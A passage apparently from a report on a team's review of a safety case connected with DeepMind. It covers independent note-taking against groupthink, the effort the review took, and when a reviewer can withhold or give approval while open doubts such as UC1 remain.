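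Each reviewer read the case and noted concerns alone before the group discussed it, which the team recommends to avoid groupthink. Separate lists would also let a team estimate how much the reviewers' concerns overlap, although six people with similar backgrounds can miss the same problems, as two models can.

The review took about four person-months, with each member working roughly one day a week for three months. The reviewers write that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have quickly rejected the case for problems they found very early and asked for the missing information before continuing.

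That option suggests a way to decide how long to search that takes less work. A reviewer can withhold approval over one serious unanswered doubt, but needs some confidence that no such doubt remains before approving a system. While UC1 is open, the operator has enough reason to cancel the January flight, and a twentieth prompt would not change that decision. It makes sense to settle UC1 and R1 first and then search the revised case more widely, since a bigger battery or a narrower claim would raise new doubts.
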